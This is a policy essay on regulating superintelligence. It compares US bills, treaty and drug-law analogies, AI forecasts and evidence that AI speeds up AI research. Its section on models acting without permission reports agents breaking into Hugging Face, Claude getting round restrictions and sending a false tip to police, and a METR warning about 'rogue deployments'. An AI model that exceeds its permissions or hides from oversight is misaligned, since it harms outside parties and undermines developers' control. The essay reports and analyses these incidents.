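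They would still have to decide which models are capable enough to trigger the wait. A company could release many small upgrades, none of which counted as a new model, and use each of them in research the next day. Anthropic plans to try a wait, but for only 14 days. A trial that short can show whether the procedure works, but it would reveal little about the burden of a 90-day delay.

Mowshowitz supports compulsory risk assessments but doubts that anyone could write a requirement that an uncooperative company couldn't game. He says that Anthropic wrote one safety document to comply with California's law and another for its real policy. He also thinks that the laboratories haven't given outside evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators inside a company can at least notice when its paperwork doesn't match what its staff are doing, so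 the third principle may matter more than the first.

Amodei's plan goes further than the draft bill Anthropic had given to congressional offices. In October, Hashim (2026) judged in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. Representative Casar thought the November plan was still too weak and repeated his call for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Unlike most of Amodei's proposals, Casar's phrase gives a regulator nothing to check.

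### Three federal bills that leave the decision to an agency

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

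| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Stage | Introduced in July, since revised | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Standard for release | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards, with power to block |

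The FRONTIER Act depends most on private judgement. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praised the original version because it would license outside organisations to assess whether a developer's safety framework is adequate, instead of writing technical standards into the statute. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that promotes such verifiers, said in a statement on Capitol Releases that "the perfect rules" would not work if Congress froze them in place. He wants verifiers to compete, which might make them faster and better but could also reward leniency, as competition did among the credit-rating agencies that approved bad mortgage bonds before 2008.

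The SAFE AI Act would deal most directly with recursive self-improvement. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, require companies to set and obey limits on how fast their models' abilities grow. CAISI could also limit the inputs to development and require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

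A limit on how fast AI capabilities grow could use the Epoch Capabilities Index despite its arbitrary scale. If models gained 14 points last year and 28 this year, they improved twice as fast this year. That ratio stays the same whatever zero point and unit Epoch AI chooses. CAISI would still have to choose the benchmarks, and companies could game them.

Maloy is a Republican, which makes the SAFE AI Act the only one of the three with formal support from both parties. Its penalties would be civil, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), so the agency could make a debatable decision without sending anyone to prison. The bill's main weakness is that, although the power to order an emergency halt would start almost at once, most other measures would start 18 months after the bill passed.

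Agencies can also miss a danger because they are short of staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed federal framework under which CAISI had to evaluate models before release but could not block them. Developers could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the check depended on the agency's capacity. The institute suggested that, with only about five frontier laboratories, the government could do the assessments itself. The American AI Security Act has the same gap. It would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, or 60 with an extension, and allow release if the review wasn't finished in time, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The deadline protects companies from indefinite delay, but it also means that a budget cut could disable the law without a vote to repeal it.

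An agency can act only on what its statute covers. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order a company to slow or shut down a system. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. But the bill covers only systems a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The break-in began inside a test of a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have applied to it. The company must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, which excludes brand-new models.

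Handing decisions to an agency doesn't remove the need for definitions either. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed requiring every AI company to obtain a public charter, as national banks do. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) points out that her framework doesn't define "AI company". Nearly every large firm now uses AI, so that omission could matter more than any uncertainty about superintelligence.

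### Chemical weapons, nuclear tests and designer drugs

Requiring a law to define superintelligence exactly would hold it to a stricter standard than many existing laws meet. Two treaties and an American drug law show what legislators have relied on instead of exact definitions.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and holds a type and quantity that suit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The treaty also lists particular chemicals, mainly to tell inspectors what to check. In 2018 attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok nerve agent that was not on the lists but still counted as a chemical weapon under the treaty. The following year, the treaty's members agreed to add such agents to the lists.

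This breadth can lead prosecutors to apply the law to minor crimes. American prosecutors used the law that implements the treaty against Carol Anne Bond, who had spread irritant chemicals on the car, mailbox and doorknob of her husband's lover. The victim got a minor burn on her thumb. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court unanimously threw out the conviction. Most of the justices reasoned that Congress would have spoken more clearly if it had meant to cover an ordinary local assault.

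The criterion works because a factory and an army use chlorine for different purposes. AI developers mostly have permitted purposes, and the fear is that their systems will do harm anyway. An AI treaty based on purpose would cover a terrorist group that trained a model to attack people, but not a well-meaning company that lost control of its model. The rule about quantities applies better to AI. A firm that says it is building a customer-service program could have trouble explaining why it needs 100,000 chips.

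The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but does not define an explosion. Negotiators left out a definition because they would have had to agree on a list of permitted experiments. The United States reads the ban as covering any experiment that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. It has accused Russia of tests that break this standard, which Russia denies. The missing definition has caused a dispute, but only about very small tests. Nobody disputed that North Korea's first test, in 2006, counted as a nuclear explosion, although its force was less than that of 1,000 tonnes of TNT.

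The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty doesn't define "explosion", but physics makes the word easier to apply. A chain reaction either sustains itself or doesn't, and seismometers on other continents can record a sizeable blast. Researchers know of no comparable threshold at which an AI system becomes superintelligent, and no instrument would detect the change from abroad. The treaty also binds governments rather than threatening individuals with prison, and it has never entered into force because several countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. The world can still respond after a forbidden nuclear test, but it may not be able to respond after the first uncontrollable AI is built.

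The American law on drug analogues sends people to prison. Chemists used to get around the list of banned drugs by altering a molecule slightly, so in 1986 Congress covered substances that are meant for human consumption and "substantially similar" to a seriously restricted drug. They must be similar both in chemical structure and in actual, claimed or intended effect. Experts often disagree about structure, and for that reason a federal judge in Colorado held in 1992 that the law was too vague to apply to one drug. But other courts have generally upheld it. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court said that any vagueness was less of a problem because prosecutors must prove the seller knew either that the substance was controlled or that it had the features that make it an analogue. The Sanders and Casar bill would have less of that protection because it also punishes recklessness.

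Case-by-case arguments about similarity to banned drugs proved slow for the many variants of fentanyl, and in 2025 Congress permanently banned them as a class, defined by their chemical structure. AI systems have no equivalent of a molecular structure from which a regulator could tell what they can do, so it would have to compare their test results. A law could cover any system with abilities substantially similar to those of one that an agency had already listed. This would include a distilled copy trained with very little compute, but not the first dangerous system, because the list would contain nothing to compare it with.

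## Whether the danger is near enough to justify law now

Each of these substitutes would take developers time or money, so a legislature needs a reason to adopt one now instead of in ten years. People who dismiss superintelligence as hype usually mean that there is no such reason. They may be claiming that companies exaggerate what AI can already do, how soon it will surpass people, or how much harm it could cause. By late 2026 there was good evidence about what AI could do, but much less about the timing or the harm.

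### Predictions about AI's abilities

Mathematics provides the clearest test. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It ran to 17.4 million lines, which Anthropic then used Claude to cut to 76,000 (Mowshowitz, *AI #196*). The hypothesis was one of the Millennium problems, famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. A December 2024 survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a problem of that kind, and their median answer was about 2054 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

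The first four forecasts below come from Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The others come from *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) by AI Forecast Ledger, an anonymous website.

| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a problem like the Riemann hypothesis around 2054 | AI researchers (median) | November 2026 |
| AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
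| AI's time horizon, at 80% success, reaches three hours by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Radiologists are obsolete by 2021 | Geoffrey Hinton | Missed |
| AI is smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Elon Musk | Missed |
| AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Sam Altman | Missed, in the Ledger's judgement |

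Neither list is a fair sample. Todd included several of his own forecasts, and the Ledger tracks only the most prominent public predictions, five of which had been settled by August 2026. Still, researchers and professional forecasters mostly underestimated progress, while famous people in the industry promised too much. Todd suggests that anyone who heard a chief executive say "six months" should have expected six to 18 months. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee the progress in mathematics, and Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast, made in July 2025, "pure fantasy".

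Time horizons have also grown faster than most people expected. In November METR reported that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours with a 50% success rate, compared with about an hour in March 2025. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus had objected to an earlier version of METR's chart, arguing that succeeding half the time isn't reliable and that the tasks involve only software. He is right that the required success rate matters. In early 2026 the horizon of Anthropic's best model was about 16 hours at 50% success but only about four at 80%.

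Naam finds a much larger gap between benchmarks and real work. Using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff, he calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. On METR's benchmark, the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, so if it grew as fast in real work, AI's performance there would be about 18 months behind.

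Naam argues that real work is improving much more slowly than that, which would make the gap wider every month. OpenAI's figures for longer tasks are more encouraging for the companies. Between March and October, its agents' success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. (Staff may have handed over different kinds of task as the models improved, so neither trend is entirely reliable.)

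The charge of hype is now wrong about mathematics and much of programming, but executives who describe current models as better than people at everything are still exaggerating. A system can settle a question that mathematicians had been unable to answer for 167 years, yet fail three times out of four at writing the code that runs finished models.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The expectation that superintelligence will arrive within a few years depends less on such feats than on recursive self-improvement. METR's report of 5 November is the best outside evidence on that. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They had access to interviews with staff, data on training, and results from unreleased models.

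METR found that Anthropic's models had gained points on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Overall, it estimated that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

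If Anthropic's pace of improvement doubled and AI supplied four fifths of the increase, Anthropic without AI would be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before. At the bottom of METR's range, AI would have added only about a quarter to the old pace. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The bottom of METR's range falls within that prediction, but METR's central estimate is far above it.

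Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a sensible reason for secrecy, but a company with thin evidence could give the same reason. METR accepts that readers have to trust its judgement more than they should.

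Anthropic's progress may have other explanations. Naam points out that the company started behind its rivals and was partly catching up. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR ruled out only training compute, not other inputs such as staff and the computing power used for experiments.

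The effect looks smaller in OpenAI's figures. According to a Russian report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's own version of the index shows its best models improving by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year for the field since late 2024. That is only 17% faster. The comparison is imperfect, because the 14 points already include an earlier jump. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four measures had sped up since 2023, apparently thanks to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But the median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at the prices customers pay. If such heavy use reliably doubled the pace of progress, it should probably have made more difference at OpenAI.

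Researchers' own impressions don't settle the matter. Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. METR had good reason to, because in its 2025 experiment, experienced programmers were 19% slower when they used AI, although they thought it was speeding them up. METR then tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools but couldn't complete it, partly because developers would no longer work without AI (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*). Their refusal suggests that the tools have become useful, but it doesn't show how useful they are.

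OpenAI asked its researchers a better question, which was what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's staff or, separately, 30% of its computing power. The answers were hypothetical, but people tend to be more careful when they have to say what they would give up. The same researchers said that people had supplied most of the main ideas behind the company's latest models. Until AI can supply such ideas, recursive self-improvement will depend on human researchers.

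### Forecasts for 2027 and after

The AI Futures Project drew the boldest conclusions from METR's report. The group became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group has since revised its forecasts both earlier and later.

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The scenario has superintelligence arriving in 2027 |
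| December 2025 | A new model puts full automation of programming three to five years later than the old one did |
| Early 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for that automation moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| November 2026 | AI that can take over AI research will probably arrive in 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts from METR's time horizons. The forecasters judge what horizon a system would need before a leading company would rather fire all its human programmers than give up AI. They then estimate how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) that would take and project when a company will have it. Their forecast was cautious partly because the model assumed AI would speed up research less before it had fully automated programming. METR's report contradicted that assumption more directly than any other.

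In November all the forecasters behind the project's update expected AI able to take over AI research to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development substantially. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. According to Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Eli Lifland's median date for AI able to take over AI research had been about 2030. The forecasters extrapolated the data in several ways, but their biggest single source was METR's partly secret report about one company. A forecast that moved by three years on the strength of that report could easily move back.

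The group checks its own record more thoroughly than most forecasters do. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At the 65% pace, the scenario's rise from automated programming to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, before allowing for any slowdown in the growth of computing power and staff.

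Others have also brought their dates forward. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Mowshowitz thinks AI able to take over AI research is slightly less likely than not to arrive in 2027, and he worries that some people are overreacting. Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, saw "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones describes his view as an outlier even among people who fear AI takeover.

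These opinions are less independent than one might assume from their number, because most of the forecasters know one another and read the same evidence. For example, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and gave a similar warning, is married to Christiano.

Before METR's report came out, Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* offered slower estimates. It put the chance of AI able to do 90% of knowledge jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Even on these estimates, waiting to legislate would carry a risk. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in the middle of 2027, most of its measures would start 18 months later, at the end of 2028, and there would be at least a one in four chance that such AI arrived first.

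A one-in-four chance of AI able to do most office work would not mean a one-in-four chance of catastrophe, since such AI might be perfectly controllable. But the argument for starting to legislate now doesn't require believing that superintelligence is coming next year, because a forecast of a 50% chance by 2034 still leaves a substantial chance that it comes much sooner.

### Slow adoption by business

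Most of the economy has changed far less than the laboratories. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. Gallup found that 16% of employees used it at work every day in the third quarter. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported some effect on operating profit, the same as the year before. American output per hour rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics put at the low end of its range over the past two years.

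Products built on AI agents have had mixed results too. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that OpenAI's shopping service, which it tested with Walmart, fell short of both companies' hopes. Walmart did better with a chatbot inside its own app, which about half the app's users have tried. Shoppers seem to prefer AI in services they already trust, and that preference has little to do with how capable the AI is.

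This is close to what the normal technology view predicts, which is that useful inventions spread slowly because organisations have to change around them. *My AI Opinions* gives even odds that at least ten years will pass between AI that could do 90% of knowledge jobs and AI that actually does half of them. Todd, who thinks almost everyone has underestimated AI, also expected it to have little effect on economic growth or employment by now, and says it has had little.

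But slow adoption is reassuring only about dangers that require wide adoption, such as mass unemployment or a power grid that depends on a faulty model. As the AI Futures Project argued in its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, AI companies can use a new model for research immediately. Some of the obstacles that slow other businesses also affect AI companies, since unreliable agents need supervision in a laboratory as they do in a bank.

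The adoption figures also can't show that AI is useless. OpenAI and Anthropic were earning $100 billion a year between them by July, and people don't usually pay that much for something that doesn't work. The spending might still be a poor investment for many buyers, as McKinsey's profit figures suggest.

### Models that acted without permission

Until 2026, people who feared losing control of AI had to argue mostly from theory and laboratory tests. That year, models acted on other people's systems without permission. In the most serious case, in July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI later paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by reward) while it improved its security, testing and monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

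In October Anthropic disclosed a series of smaller incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Usually it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case Claude sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune. Anthropic said the effects were minimal, but it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

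One reading is that the companies tested their models carelessly. They gave capable agents difficult goals and left them a route to the outside world, which some of the agents used. This would be a safety failure, like a factory testing a powerful machine without a guard rail, rather than a rebellion by the agents. The remedy would then be ordinary engineering, which a law could require without mentioning superintelligence.

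The other reading is that the incidents were an early, mild form of losing control. Nobody had asked the models to get around the restrictions. The models seem to have put finishing the task or getting a high score before what their developers wanted, and that kind of fault would matter most in a far more capable system. The companies took weeks or months to discover the incidents. In June, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described a broader study of the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge.

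These readings are compatible, since better security would have stopped most of the incidents whatever the models were trying to do. But Anthropic's disclosure covered internal use as well as evaluations, and a company can't cut its models off from everything they need to do their work. If models keep working around restrictions in everyday use after the companies have repaired their tests, careless testing will not fully explain it. None of the incidents, including a false tip to the police, came close to a catastrophe, let alone the disempowerment of humanity.

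METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports address the danger more directly. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. In a second review, published on 20 October, METR considered Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Its best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. But it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

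METR agrees with those who say that today's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but the reason it gave will weaken as models improve. Sixteen days later, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Unless safeguards improve quickly too, a low risk in July 2026 is poor evidence of a low risk in 2028. The incidents and reviews also don't support any particular probability of extinction. Someone who thinks very capable models will be easy to correct can accept all of this evidence and still expect no disaster.

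### Banning something that does not exist

In an exchange with Andrea Miotti in the magazine *Persuasion*, *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* objected that one cannot ban what does not exist. This is wrong as a general rule, because governments have banned several things before anyone had made or widely used them.

In October 1995 governments agreed to ban the use and transfer of laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Prototypes existed, and a Chinese company was offering one for sale, but no army had made such lasers a regular weapon. The treaty defines permanent blindness as irreversible loss of sight that leaves a person with vision worse than 20/200 using both eyes. A person with 20/200 vision sees at 20 feet what most people can see at 200. The drafters could be this precise because doctors already knew how lasers damage eyes. But the treaty doesn't forbid governments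 to develop or own the weapons.

Human cloning is a closer parallel, because nobody had cloned a person when governments began to forbid it, and as far as anyone knows nobody has since. Scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. Less than a year later, European countries opened for signature a treaty that prohibits creating a human being genetically identical to another.

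A British law of 1990 shows how an early definition can go wrong. It regulated embryos "where fertilisation is complete", but the method that produced Dolly the sheep doesn't use fertilisation. In November 2001 the High Court held that the law therefore didn't cover cloned embryos. Within three weeks Parliament made it a crime, with up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman an embryo created by any means other than fertilisation. (The House of Lords decided in 2003 that the old law had covered cloned embryos after all.) Parliament could act so fast because it only had to forbid one physical step, which a doctor could hardly take by accident, and didn't have to define a clone.

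Developing superintelligence involves no equally obvious step. A developer might produce it unintentionally, after a training run that looked much like the previous one. The nearest equivalents would be training above a certain amount of compute, or letting AI do all of a company's AI research without people. A better version of the objection would therefore be that superintelligence is hard to ban because nobody can recognise it in advance. Legislators would also meet far more resistance than they did over clones or blinding lasers, because hardly anyone expected to get rich from those.

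Legislators who banned blinding lasers and human cloning could look at prototype lasers and a cloned sheep. Frontier models offer similar but weaker evidence about superintelligence. Biologists had good reason to think that a cloning method that worked in sheep might work in people, since both are mammals, but researchers disagree about whether today's AI methods lead to superintelligence at all.

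Congress's failure to ban human cloning is a warning to the sponsors of a ban on superintelligence. The House voted for a cloning ban in 2001 and again in 2003, but both bills also covered cloned embryos for medical research, which many senators wanted to allow, and the Senate passed neither. The United States still has no federal law against cloning a person, although almost nobody in Congress has ever supported doing so. Sanders and Casar run a similar risk by putting a superintelligence ban in the same bill as a pause on other advanced AI.
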